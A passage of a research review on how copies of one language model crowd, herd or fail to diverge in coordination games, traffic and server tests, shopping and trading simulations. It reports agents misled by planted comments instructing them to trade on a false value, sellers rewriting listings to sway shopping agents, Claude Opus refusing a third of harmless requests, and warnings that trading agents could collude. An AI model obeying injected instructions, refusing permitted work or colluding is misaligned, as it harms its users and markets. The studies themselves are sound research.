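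The coin-flip rate is also a demanding standard for agents that want to score points. If the other three agents flip coins, a request succeeds half the time, while holding back succeeds only when all three make requests, one time in eight, so each agent gains by requesting more often. In the equilibrium where all four make requests with the same probability, that probability is about 65%, and the resource is overloaded in 57% of rounds. The smaller models were close to this overload rate, and only the larger ones were well above it.

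Mori and Johnson warn that the runs also differed in their personality prompts and in how the agents randomised, so model size may not explain the gap. The 72.5% is also hard to reconcile with another of their results. Overload requires requests from at least three of the four agents, so if 72.5% of rounds were overloaded, the average agent should have contributed to overload in at least 54% of all rounds. Yet they assign 19 of the 20 agents in their four-agent runs with large models to a cluster whose members did so in only 21% of rounds on average.

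### Why the studies disagree

| | Chong and colleagues | Johnson | Mori and Johnson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 11 | 7, with further tests at 11 and 15 | 3 or 4 |
| Capacity | At most 5 winners | 1 to 6 | 1 or 2 |
| Models | Gemini 3.1 Pro and Flash-Lite | Small GPT-2, Pythia and OPT models | Older GPT, Gemini and Claude models |
| Main measure | Score of one model minus the other | Share of rounds with overload | Share of rounds with overload |
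| Simple benchmark | Fair coin flips | Random requests matched to capacity | Random requests matched to capacity |

The studies differ most importantly in what they measure. In the minority game the two sides are interchangeable, so agents do badly mainly when they move together. When agents share a resource with a fixed capacity, they can also overload it by making too many requests, even if they act independently. Mixing models may reduce the first problem without affecting the second. Random requests matched to the capacity are so hard to beat because they avoid both problems.

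It is unclear whether copies of stronger models behave more alike. The Pro agents were more correlated than the Flash-Lite agents, and the larger models in Mori and Johnson's runs caused more overload. But neither experiment isolates the effect of a model's strength, and two newer frontier models did well in one-shot games between pairs of copies. Communication may matter too. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025), Takata, Masumori and Ikegami let 20 GPT-4o agents talk while deciding whether to go to the bar. According to Mori and Johnson, attendance stayed only slightly above the limit.

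The benefit of mixing models is equally uncertain. Measuring it would require comparing a group of copies with a group of different models that is the same size and makes the same number of requests on average, which none of these studies did.

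## Copies of a language model that are rewarded for choosing differently

An agent in the minority game has to predict which side most other models will choose and avoid choosing the same side as its own copies. Other experiments test the second task alone, by rewarding copies of one model only for making different choices.

### Two copies and one choice

Suppose two copies each pick a hotel and are rewarded only if they pick different ones. Like the two robots midway between charging bays, they always fail if they have the same input and make no random choices, because they pick the same hotel however well they reason.

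Randomness helps the copies choose differently, but only up to a point. If each copy picks the Grand with probability *p*, they end up in different hotels with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 18% when *p* is 0.9 and peaks at 50% when *p* is one half, so the best rule that both copies can follow is to flip a fair coin, which still puts them in the same hotel half the time.

Choosing differently gets easier with more options. An agent that picks at random from *n* equally likely options differs from the other agent with probability (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 90% with ten options and 99% with a hundred. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can guarantee this success rate whatever the other agent does.

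It gets harder with more agents. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove that if *N* agents all choose from *K* options with the same odds, the chance that no two of them match is at most

(1 − 1/*K*)(1 − 2/*K*) … (1 − (*N* − 1)/*K*)

If eight agents each pick one of eight options independently and uniformly at random, the chance that they all pick different ones is about 0.2%. Even with 64 options it is only 63%. The chance also falls when agents have to choose repeatedly. Suppose two copies have to collect eight objects in four rounds, each taking one per round, without ever reaching for the same one. Their best chance of success is 7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2, or 27%. The last factor is 1/2 because only two objects remain in the final round.

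### Naming a different city

In November 2025, Ballestero and colleagues put 12 open questions to 301 people and 16 language models, which asked for a city, a colour, a positive number and so on. In the "picking" treatment, any valid answer would do. In the "coordination" treatment, respondents earned a reward only if they gave the same answer as another respondent of the same kind. In the "divergence" treatment, they earned it only if their answers differed. Each model answered each question 50 times per treatment, with no memory of its other answers. The table shows how often two randomly drawn answers to the same question matched.

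| Treatment | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking | 14% | 58% | 36% |
| Coordination | 31% | 72% | 52% |
| Divergence | 4% | 27% | 8% |

The copies were much better than people at matching and much worse at differing. They did respond to the reward for differing, since their agreement fell from 58% to 27%, but part of that fall may have come from an instruction to think thoroughly, which was in the divergence prompt but not the picking prompt. When Ballestero and colleagues added this instruction to the picking prompt, which offered no reward for differing, agreement dropped from 57% to 45% among the 14 models they could still test.

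The models also varied widely around this average, though all 16 did worse than people. In the divergence treatment, copies of DeepSeek-R1 agreed 11% of the time and copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro 12%, compared with 39% for GPT-4o. Copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed 93% of the time, and 50 responses to a question included fewer than two different answers on average.

The models generally interpreted the task correctly. In the divergence treatment, their written reasoning dealt mostly with finding an obscure answer. But obscurity doesn't separate copies, because if one copy rejects Paris as too obvious and picks a little-known town, the other may well do so for the same reason and pick the same town.

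The models also had plenty of answers to choose from. When told to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies agreed only 12% of the time. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, also reduced agreement, as did giving each copy a persona based on one of the human participants. Neither change brought agreement down to the human rate, and both made copies worse at matching when matching was the goal.

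Pairing different models helped most, cutting agreement from 27% to 8%. Unlike the minority-game studies, which could not isolate the benefit of mixing models, this comparison keeps the task and the number of agents the same. Ballestero and colleagues show how such a difference can matter in a market. In their example, two firms hire from the same pool, where half the applicants are highly productive. Each firm uses an AI agent that reads either CVs or letters, which are equally informative. If the agents read different documents, 73% of each firm's recruits are highly productive, compared with 69% if both read the same kind, because the same applicants then mislead both firms.

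### Predicting an agent that reasons in the same way

In the experiment by Sinishaw and colleagues, copies of several open-weight models tended to make the same pick when they should have differed, even though every model was told it was playing a copy of itself. The same tendency helped in games that reward both players for cooperating, where Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B scored 0.7 to 0.9 on a scale with the equilibrium at 0 and the best joint outcome at 1. Larger open-weight models did no better than smaller ones.

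Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that knowing about the copy can push both agents towards the same rule of thumb, but their experiment can't confirm this because it had no comparison group without the information. Ballestero and colleagues did include such a comparison. They found that telling models they faced an identical copy reduced agreement in the divergence treatment by two percentage points and made the models slightly better at matching. By contrast, *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in a cooperative game requiring a shared convention, agents did worse after learning that their partner was an identical instance with a different role. They tended to describe whichever convention they had chosen as the only natural one.

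The two frontier models in Sinishaw and colleagues' study did much better, and Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the best joint outcome in five of the seven kinds of game. Each trial made one copy Player 1 and the other Player 2, and the frontier models may have used that difference to divide the roles in games where success requires two different actions. Exact copies with the same input could not have done this reliably.

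Yuan and colleagues found that labels alone aren't enough to stop copies from colliding. They asked two copies of Qwen3.5 to collect eight targets in ten steps. A target counted only if exactly one agent selected it. At a temperature of zero, the agents never finished, even when one was labelled "Leader" and the other "Follower". They chose the same target, collided, changed their choices in the same way and collided again. The labels distinguished the agents but didn't assign targets to them.

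At a temperature of 0.7, the agents finished the task 41% of the time. When each agent predicted the other's next choice before making its own, they finished 73% of the time, even though only about 30% of the predictions were right. In a reversed version of the task, where both agents had to select the same target, more than 90% of the predictions were right, but the agents did even better without making them.

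When an agent predicts what its copy will do, it repeats its own reasoning. If that reasoning favours the red ball, the agent expects its copy to take the red ball and takes the blue one instead. The copy does the same, and both predictions are wrong because both agents acted on them.

Yuan and colleagues got much better results, with success rising to 99%, by having each agent work out how to divide the whole task. For example, both agents might assign the odd-numbered targets on a list to the Leader and the even-numbered ones to the Follower. The copies' similarity now helps them, because both arrive at the same division and each can find its own part. This requires roles that every agent knows, and bidders in an anonymous auction normally don't have such roles.

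### Fifty drivers and four messages

The two-road experiment by Ezaki and colleagues shows what happens when copies try to anticipate one another day after day. If *n* of *N* drivers take a road, the trip takes

20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes

When a share *p* of the drivers takes one road, the average over everyone is *p*(20 + 80*p*) + (1 − *p*)(20 + 80(1 − *p*)), which simplifies to

60 + 160(*p* − ½)²

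The cost therefore depends only on how far the split is from even.

Ezaki and colleagues tested groups of 50 GPT-5.4 mini agents choosing between two roads. Each group received no report, a tip naming the emptier road, the same tip with a warning that others would follow it, or both roads' travel times from the day before. They ran each of the four versions ten times, for 60 rounds per run.

| Daily message | Share of agents choosing the road that was emptier the day before | Average trip |
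|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 96 minutes |
| Both travel times | 69% | 71 minutes |
| Tip | 54% | 64 minutes |
| Tip and warning | 4% | 95 minutes |

The top and bottom rows are almost equally bad because 96% and 4% are equally far from one half. Without a report, nearly all the agents take the road that was emptier the day before, so the crowd changes roads every day. With the warning, nearly all of them avoid that road. It therefore stays emptier, the next day's tip is the same, and the crowd stays on the other road.

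Anticipating the crowd doesn't help when every copy does it in the same way. Suppose drivers who are all copies choose between Routes A and B, and B was emptier yesterday. With one step of reasoning, they all take B. With two, they expect the rush to B and all take A. Each further step moves them all to the other road, so extra reasoning never splits them between the two.

The agents didn't learn from experience to correct the mistake either, although a driver on the crowded road could have saved more than an hour by switching alone. In groups of 20, agents with the warning switched after only 3% of slow trips, and the few that reached the fast road almost always went back to the slow one the next day. Ezaki and colleagues extended all ten runs with the warning to 100 rounds, and the crowding persisted in every run. In one run, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching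 or crowding a road. These explanations may not reflect how the model made its choices, but they are consistent with how rarely the agents switched.

The agents changed their behaviour as soon as the message changed. When the researchers replaced the tip and warning with travel times halfway through a run, at least 96% of the agents chose the road they had been avoiding. This only moved the traffic jam, and the average trip that day took 94 to 100 minutes, before falling to around 70 over the following days. When the researchers replaced travel times with the tip and warning, no agent chose the road that the tip recommended.

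When agents had both the tip and the warning, adding the travel times reduced the average trip from 95 minutes to 86. When they had only the tip, adding the times raised the average from 64 minutes to 80, because too many agents then followed the tip. More information can therefore help or hurt, depending on which option the group already favours.

Every prompt, including the one without a report, had an instruction to consider how other drivers might react. This instruction may have encouraged the second-guessing, so agents might behave differently without it.

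### Warning only some of the drivers

A warning can improve traffic if only a minority receives it. In groups of 20 agents where the rest saw travel times, Ezaki and colleagues measured these averages:

| Agents warned | Average trip |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71 minutes |
| 5 | 65 minutes |
| 10 | 69 minutes |
| 15 | 80 minutes |
| 20 | 95 minutes |

About 70% of the agents with travel times choose the emptier road, which is too many, while only 4% of the warned agents do. If a share *x* of the group receives the warning and nobody's behaviour changes as a result of the mixing, the two tendencies balance when

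0.70(1 − *x*) + 0.04*x* = 0.50

This gives an *x* of about 0.30, close to the best shares in the experiment (5 of 20 agents and 12 of 50). The agents still run the same model, but different inputs make them act differently. The balance was less exact than the formula predicts because the groups kept fluctuating from day to day.

### Other models and more reasoning

Even without a warning, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash followed the tip in only about a quarter of their choices. The warning cut this to 13% but added only about three minutes to the average trip with Haiku and five with Gemini. It made the agents' average choice more lopsided, which lengthened trips, but it also made the split steadier from day to day, which offset most of that increase.

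More reasoning had opposite effects on two OpenAI models. At a slightly higher temperature than in the main experiment, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 91.5 minutes with the warning and no reasoning. Low reasoning effort cut this to 70.0 minutes and medium effort to 74.7, and the groups no longer locked onto one road. The newer GPT-6 Luna averaged 78.4 minutes with the warning and no reasoning, but 89.5 at its default medium effort.

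At that default setting, Luna stuck to one road even when it received only the tip, and the average trip took 92.4 minutes. In the run the researchers examined, 88% of its stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4 mini with the same tip, so Luna's agents apparently worked out the warning for themselves. A model that anticipates the crowd without being warned can therefore do worse among its copies than one that takes a traffic tip at face value.

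### People on the same roads

Ezaki and colleagues also recruited 240 people to play in twelve rooms of 20 and paid a bonus for shorter trips. Half the rooms received travel times and half received the tip and warning. The average trip took 62 minutes with either message, the same as if everyone had tossed a coin. Groups of 20 GPT agents averaged 73 minutes with travel times and 96 with the tip and warning.

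People achieved this because some consistently took the recommended road and others consistently avoided it. Their choices were not random, since each person's habits in the first half of the session predicted their habits in the second half well. The two tendencies happened to balance, with 51% of choices going to the emptier road. GPT agents varied far less from one another. With the warning, 98 out of 100 took the recommended road in fewer than a tenth of the rounds. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the people's instructions did not ask them to think about how others would react.

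In 24 more rooms, another 240 people shared the roads with GPT agents, and everyone received the tip and warning. The people knew that some players were AI-controlled but not how many.

| Agents among 20 players | People who took the recommended road | Average trip, people | Average trip, agents | Average trip, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | 61.3 minutes | 61.2 minutes | 61.3 minutes |
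| 10 | 83% | 57.2 minutes | 66.5 minutes | 61.9 minutes |
| 15 | 91% | 43.5 minutes | 80.2 minutes | 71.0 minutes |

Five agents did little harm, although they all took the same road in every round, because the people chose their roads in a way that balanced the traffic. With 15 agents, there were too few people to do this. If all 15 agents take one road, the best the five people can do is take the other, which gives the agents trips of 80 minutes and the people trips of 40. The actual results were close to that. As with the strong model in the minority game, the disadvantage of running the same model as others depends on how many do so.

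The people gained without understanding why. At the end they estimated that between 63% and 69% of the players were AI, whether the true share was 25%, 50% or 75%. They seem to have stayed on a road when it was fast and left it when it was slow, which the agents failed to do. A commuter who delegated the choice to an agent would have spent almost twice as long on the road as one who didn't, a difference that the group average of 71 minutes doesn't show.

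### A recovered server that nobody tries, then everybody

Copies can also leave capacity unused when it grows. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one computing job each and two servers to send it to. Server A was down at first, then recovered and could complete six jobs a round. Server B could complete two a round throughout. The status report was two rounds out of date, so it still showed A as down after A had recovered. The agents had only four rounds to finish their jobs.

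To test whether agents would discover that A had recovered, the researchers sent every agent to B for two rounds and then let the remaining 12 agents choose. Under the basic instructions, with or without a reminder of the rules, no copy of GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5 tried A in 1,152 decisions. This changed only when the agents were given a 69-word explanation that A could recover and the status report made clear how old its information was. Haiku then chose A 99% of the time and Luna 58%. Luna's more even split produced the better result, with 7.5 of the eight possible jobs completed in that round, compared with 6.1 for Haiku, because almost all the Haiku agents went to A and left B idle.

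Proof that A was working led to the same crowding. In another test, nine jobs remained with one round to go, and every agent saw a record of a successful request at A. If *m* agents choose A and the rest choose B, the number of completed jobs is

min(*m*, 6) + min(9 − *m*, 2)

The agents complete eight jobs when A receives six or seven requests, but only six jobs when it receives nine. If each agent chooses independently with the same odds, the average number of completed jobs is highest, at 7.40, when each picks A about 74% of the time.

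None of the five models tested reached this figure. Luna, Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 sent all or nearly all their valid requests to A and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured the smaller server and completed 4.88. As on the two roads, an agent could easily do better by leaving the crowded option. When the other eight agents choose A, the ninth has a two-thirds chance of success there but is certain to succeed at B.

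Telling the agents that nine of them were competing did not solve the problem. Haiku still chose A every time. Luna's response depended on the layout of the report. The share of its requests that went to A rose from 71% to 92% in one layout and fell from 100% to 80% in the other. The agents still all had the same information, which gave none of them a reason to act differently from the rest.

Giving each agent a different number between 0 and 1, without saying what it was for, helped. To check that the difference between the numbers mattered, Ezaki and colleagues also ran groups in which all nine agents saw the same number. Across 24 groups, both versions used the same numbers equally often, and therefore the same prompts, so they differed only in how the numbers were distributed among the groups.

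| Model | Jobs completed without a number | With one number for the whole group | With a different number for each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

In an earlier test, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7, and chose B two-thirds of the time when it was higher. This sends a few agents to B if their numbers differ, but most of the group if they share a high number, and some groups completed as few as two jobs. Sol chose A almost equally often in the two versions, 160 and 158 times out of 216, so the versions differed mainly in how its choices were grouped.

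Haiku ignored the number and Luna barely used it, much like the Gemini agents in Chong and colleagues' minority game. Opus refused a third of the requests that contained a number. An explicit rule that sent agents with numbers below 0.22 to B and all others to A worked for Haiku and Sol, which followed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs on average. A looser version that let agents with higher numbers choose freely helped Haiku but hurt Luna, whose free agents also went to B more than half the time.

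Crowding was harmless when there was enough capacity or time. With six jobs left instead of nine, A could handle them all. With nine jobs and an extra round, the agents that A had turned away could try again before the deadline. In both cases Luna and Haiku still crowded onto A but finished every job they could have.

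## Shoppers and traders that run on the same language model

The agents that crowded onto one server lost jobs because the server could complete only six a round. But a shop can order more of a popular product, and traders who all buy an underpriced share push its price closer to its value. So in these markets, copies of a language model can sometimes make the same choice without hurting one another.

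### Eight products on one page

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online store to see which products AI shopping agents choose. Each page showed eight listings taken from Amazon, in two rows of four. The listings covered eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines. An agent received a screenshot of the page and a prompt to pick something good for a typical person, then put one item in the basket. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, all current in 2025.

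Claude Sonnet 4 chose one fitness watch, the Fitbit Inspire, 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. Random choice would have picked each watch 12.5% of the time. In some categories the agents made most of their purchases from a few products, and they never chose the Amazon Basics or Arrow staplers.

A product's position on the page also affected the models' choices. All three favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the left-hand column, Claude the two middle columns and Gemini the right-hand half. If all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would choose the top-left one an estimated 37% of the time. Telling an agent to ignore position made little difference.

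Allouah and colleagues shuffled the products for every trial, so their figures probably understate how often copies would choose the same product in a store that shows everyone the same page. With eight identical products, two copies of GPT-4.1 would pick the same one 21% of the time on a shared page, but only 12.5% of the time if each saw the products in its own random order. A store could spread purchases across products by shuffling its listings for each visitor.

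Customers' own preferences would also spread purchases across more products. When the prompt specified a budget, a colour or a brand, the newest models almost always chose a product that matched. Purchases are likely to be most concentrated for things that people don't care enough about to describe, such as staplers.

When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agents' purchases shifted substantially between products, and the agents went from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top row. A seller could lose much of its demand this way without changing anything, because every customer's agent would receive the update at about the same time. Sellers can also influence many copies at once. In the mock store, an AI agent that rewrote a product's description raised the product's market share by an average of 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending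 on the model that was shopping.

### When a shared favourite becomes expensive

Suppose 1,000 people each send a copy of the same language model to buy a watch, and 450 of the copies choose the same watch. If the manufacturer can make more at the same cost per watch, it sells 450 at the usual price. Rival manufacturers lose sales, but the buyers don't make one another worse off by choosing the same watch. The manufacturer might later raise its price if its rivals leave the market, but the cause would be ordinary market power rather than copies outbidding one another.

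The result changes if the watch is a limited edition of 300 and the manufacturer sells it by uniform-price auction. Say each of the 450 buyers values it at $100, and could instead get a plentiful rival watch, worth $90 to them, for $60. The rival would leave a buyer $30 better off, so a buyer should bid at most $70 for the limited edition. Because there are more bids than watches, the auction closes at $70. Without the rival watch, the copies would bid $100 each and the winners would gain nothing.

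Prices therefore spike only when supply is fixed and prices respond to demand, and they spike more when buyers have no good substitute. Concert tickets and hotel rooms often meet these conditions.

When shops keep their prices fixed, as many do, the favourite sells out and 150 buyers move on to their second choice. Copies are likely to share that second choice, so it may sell out next.

### How alike different models trade

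Nobody can quickly make more of a company's shares, so heavy buying raises their price at once. But a share also has a fundamental value, the present worth of the income its owner can expect, and traders who agree on that value can move the price towards it.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, first measured how similarly seven language models trade. They gave each model 64 scenarios that varied the gap between price and value, the recent price trend, the share's volatility and analysts' views. They averaged five answers per scenario, then separated the part of each order that responded to the gap from the rest.

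Suppose a model normally orders 10 shares when the price is $20 too low. If it orders 13 after an optimistic analyst report and 8 after a pessimistic one, the differences from its normal order are +3 and −2. Two models are correlated if these differences tend to rise and fall together.

When *N* models trade, the variance of their average leftover is

(1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N* + *ρσ*²

where *σ*² is the variance for one model and *ρ* is the average correlation between models. The first term shrinks as more models join, but the second doesn't. Ross and colleagues put *σ*² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, so *ρ* is about 0.48. Averaging eight such models cuts the variance only to about 0.011, whereas eight independent models would cut it to 0.003.

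More capable models agreed more, even though the researchers measured capability with general benchmarks unrelated to trading. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. This is a reason to doubt that traders can avoid making the same trades as others by switching to another company's model, but the sample is small. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, each of which appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent. The leftovers also include sensible responses to analysts and trends, which good traders might well share.

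### Why more model traders improved the price

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in one share over 100 rounds. The share's value started at $100, jumped to $120 after about a third of the rounds and fell to $90 after two-thirds. Copies of one model traded alongside noise traders, who bought and sold at random. A market maker offered to buy from and sell to everyone at prices 0.5% apart, and moved the price after each round in proportion to net orders.

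As copies replaced noise traders, the price stayed closer to value. This happened with all three models that the researchers tested. Suppose a share *s* of the traders are copies, each orders *λ* shares for every dollar of gap, and *δ* measures how strongly orders move the price. Leaving out the noise, the gap after each round is the old gap multiplied by

1 − *sδλ*

If *δλ* is 0.3 and copies make up a fifth of the market, a gap of $20 shrinks to $10.80 in ten rounds. If all the traders are copies, it shrinks to less than $1. The copies don't need to act differently from one another, because they can all see from the price how much of the gap remains, and they stop buying when it closes.

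This works as long as the orders are not too large for the market. If *sδλ* exceeds 1, the copies overshoot, and if it exceeds 2, each overshoot is larger than the last, as with the drivers who corrected their routes too strongly. The simulated markets seem to have been well short of that point. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite placed the largest orders per dollar of gap, with *λ* at about 1.51, and had the smallest average error, $1.33. Claude Sonnet 4.6 placed the smallest orders per dollar of gap, with *λ* at 1.15, and had an average error of $2.10.

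However, the comparison favours the models, because they received a signal of the share's fair value while the traders they replaced had no information. The experiment shows that copies can act together on good information, but it does not show that they can find it or that they would improve on informed human traders.

In another version, every agent saw eight comments each round claiming that the fair-value signal was 25% to 30% too high and telling it to trade on a lower figure. If the true value was $120, an agent that believed the comments would value the share at about $92 to $96. It would then sell at a price of $100, which is $20 below the true value.

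The copies now moved the price away from value, and the more copies there were, the further it moved. When all the traders were copies, the average error was five to seven times what it was with noise traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, Claude Haiku 4.5 54% and Gemini 68%. With harmless commentary, all three had always traded in the right direction.

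It is hard to say how much of this came from sharing a model, because each market contained only one model and every agent read the same false comments, which included an instruction to act on them. A mixture of models might have done just as badly. The market experiments also don't directly test whether better models create more risk. That argument combines the finding that capable models agree more with the finding that agreement is harmful when the shared information is wrong.

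### Bubbles that reward agreement

Traders in those markets received an outside signal of value. In many real markets, however, people buy because they expect others to pay more later, so a shared forecast can become nearly self-fulfilling.

Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, studied this with a classic laboratory experiment. Six agents advise pension funds by forecasting the price of a share over 50 periods. The share pays an average dividend of 3 and cash earns 5% interest, so its fundamental value is 3/0.05 = 60. The actual price depends on the forecasts for the next period:

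price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

If all six agents forecast 60, the price is 60. But if they all forecast 80, the price is about 79, so they are nearly right. They can even be exactly right during a bubble, if they all expect the amount above 60 to grow by 5% each period.

Agents earn up to 1,300 points a period for an accurate forecast and nothing if they miss by more than 7. If five agents forecast 80 and the sixth forecasts the true value of 60, the price is about 76, so the five earn around 850 points each and the sixth earns nothing. This is the reverse of the hotel market, because agents do best by making the same choice as the others, even when that choice is a bad estimate of value.

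Saxena and colleagues tested 15 models in groups of six copies, and counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods. Some frontier models settled on the fundamental price. Some weaker models avoided bubbles without forecasting in a fully rational way, and others produced bubbles much like those of human participants. A market made up of copies of one model can therefore be very stable or very unstable, depending on the model.

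Mixing models did not reliably prevent bubbles. With the same mixture, the price could stay near 60 in one run and form repeated bubbles in the next. Bubbles sometimes formed even when only a minority of the agents ran models that produced them on their own. Advanced models that had kept to the fundamental price began to follow trends when others did. This could raise their earnings at the expense of less sophisticated agents, but also make the market more volatile. The payment rule encourages trend-following because it pays agents for forecasting the price, not for buying at a low one.

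*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) repeated well-known experiments on herding, where each investor has some private information and can also see what others did. Language models relied more on their private information than people do, which would tend to reduce bubbles. But the researchers could lead the models to follow the herd by telling them to maximise profit, so a firm's instructions may matter as much as its choice of model.

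### A rule that sells everything at once

Traders who share a model may all prefer the same company, but they usually sell other shares to buy its shares. When they all do this, the company's share price rises and the others fall, while the market as a whole hardly moves. A market-wide fall requires them to sell most of their shares together. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, argues that automatic risk controls are more likely to cause this than shared opinions are.

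Kohli simulated AI advisers that manage 5% of the market for many clients. The advisers hold 20 large US shares, with returns drawn from randomly rearranged blocks of real data from 1990 to 2022. Each adviser forms a view of the shares, adjusts the client's holdings and checks the risk every day. Half the clients have a volatility target, so their advisers sell shares when prices become more variable. If the target is 12% and measured volatility rises to 24%, the adviser sells half the shares. Almost a third of the clients have a rule that halves their holdings after a loss of more than 15%.

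The advisers' views are not very diverse, however many clients there are. Kohli calculates the equivalent number of independent investors as

1 / [(1 − *h*)(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)*H*)]

Here *h* is the fraction of a view that reflects the client's own circumstances, *ρ* is the fraction of the models' views that is common to all models, and *H* is the chance that two random clients use the same provider. With *h* at 0.4, *ρ* at 0.48 and *H* at 0.66, the result is 2.0. Even an unlimited number of equally popular providers would raise it only to 3.5.

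Kohli's main metric is tail liquidation, the smallest market fall caused by the advisers' own trading among the worst 1% of five-day periods. It was 1.4% in one set of simulations and nearly 2% in another. The table shows how various interventions changed it.

| Measure | Change in tail liquidation |
|---|---|
| Ten equally popular providers | 0% |
| More personalised views | +3% to +6% |
| Strong random noise added to each adviser's views | +12% |
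| Sales spread over five days | −24% |
| Varied settings for the risk controls | −52% |
| A participation breaker | −35% |
| Spread sales, varied settings and a breaker together | −63% |

The participation breaker limits the advisers to 10% of a day's trading volume once their combined orders reach 20%. Used alone, it was active on about 15% of days. Combined with the other two measures, it was active on fewer than 1%, because the advisers then rarely all sold at once.

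Randomness helped the hotel agents because they tossed a coin over the choice that caused the crowding. Kohli's noise changed each adviser's opinion of individual shares but not the rule that made them all sell, so it mostly generated needless trades and made things worse. Varying the settings of the risk controls changes the rule itself, so some advisers sell early in a crisis and others later or not at all.

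The best remedy also depends on which rule the advisers use. When every adviser used a volatility target, varied settings cut tail liquidation by 65% and slower selling cut it by 19%. When they all used loss limits, slower selling cut it by 34%, while varied settings had no clear effect. Clients already reached their loss limits at different times because they held different amounts of shares.

Another comparison supports the emphasis on automation. Advisers that checked and traded every day caused 1.5 to 1.9 times as much tail liquidation as a traditional automated service that acted on the same views but reviewed each client once a month, on staggered dates.

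The evidence that using the same model crowds trading in individual stocks is weaker than Kohli's conclusions suggest. When advisers acted more boldly on their views, price distortions between stocks grew by about a third. But moving from one dominant provider to ten equal ones reduced these distortions by only about 5% among the bolder advisers, and had no measurable effect among the others. More personalised advice reduced them by 10% to 15%. The crowding evidently came from correlated views, and changing providers did little to reduce it because the models were already so similar.

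### How much depends on the assumptions

Kohli's advisers follow fixed rules and are not language models. The 0.48 figure for agreement between models comes from Ross and colleagues' experiment with seven models. The market shares are for chatbots in general, where one provider had 80.5% of usage in September 2026. Shares in financial advice may differ. The main result depends most on the proportions of clients with each risk control. Kohli assumes these proportions based on older investment strategies, because there is not yet enough AI-managed money to measure them.

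The size of the remedy's effect is fairly robust within the model. Kohli changed 14 assumptions, including how strongly orders move prices and how quickly the effect fades, and the three measures together still cut tail liquidation by 59% to 70%, at no measurable cost to clients. But these tests kept the model's basic structure, in which ordinary views mostly move money between shares and risk controls cause the general selling.

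In another of Kohli's experiments, an error made advisers pessimistic about all shares for five days. The market fell by 1.05% when the error affected a provider with 80% of clients, but by only 0.19% when it affected one of ten equal providers. Having more providers therefore limits the damage from a fault in one company's model. It didn't help when the same false news reached every provider, as the market fell by about 1.2% whether there was one dominant provider or ten equal ones.

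Kohli also replayed past crises with AI advisers managing a tenth of the market. They would have deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points, or 2.5 with the three measures in place. In 2008 they would have made the lowest point slightly less severe, because they sold early in a slow decline and started buying again before the bottom. These replays leave out bargain hunters who might buy when the advisers sell and rivals who might sell ahead of them.

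Kohli also did not test whether an adviser would want to sell slowly if its rivals did not, because each measure applied to the whole group. If the others are about to spend five days selling, a single adviser could get better prices by selling fast, the same temptation the manufacturers faced on the first day. A regulator might therefore have to require slower selling.

### The Bank of England's warnings

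Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned in a June speech, *Agents of change* (2026), that AI agents could amplify volatility in a crisis if they respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers. She suggested that markets might need a way to limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a meltdown, and that designers might build public goals into the agents' objectives.

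Breeden's evidence supports concern about the future more than about the present. She cited a review by the Financial Markets Standards Board, an industry body, to show that trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research. She cited work by the UK's AI Security Institute on misaligned models as evidence for the risk that an agent's goals drift. She had no results on herding itself, though an experiment was in progress.

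That experiment is *Project Logos* (2026), which the Bank for International Settlements runs with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Language models act as portfolio managers in a simulated market. The researchers plan to compare them with rule-based agents, look for the causes of correlated behaviour and test possible interventions. In April, Breeden had mentioned such work in a letter to Parliament's Treasury Committee, which had accused the Bank of England of a "wait and see" approach. According to Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026), she said the tests would focus on herding that could worsen sell-offs.

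Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, gave a speech called *Principals and Agents* in November 2026. He warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, the ease with which people can trade without moving the price (Jakubowski 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Hall had made a similar argument since 2024, when he said in a speech that trading agents might improve efficiency in good times but leave the market "increasingly brittle and highly correlated" (quoted in Pound Sterling Live, *Unstoppable in a Crisis*).

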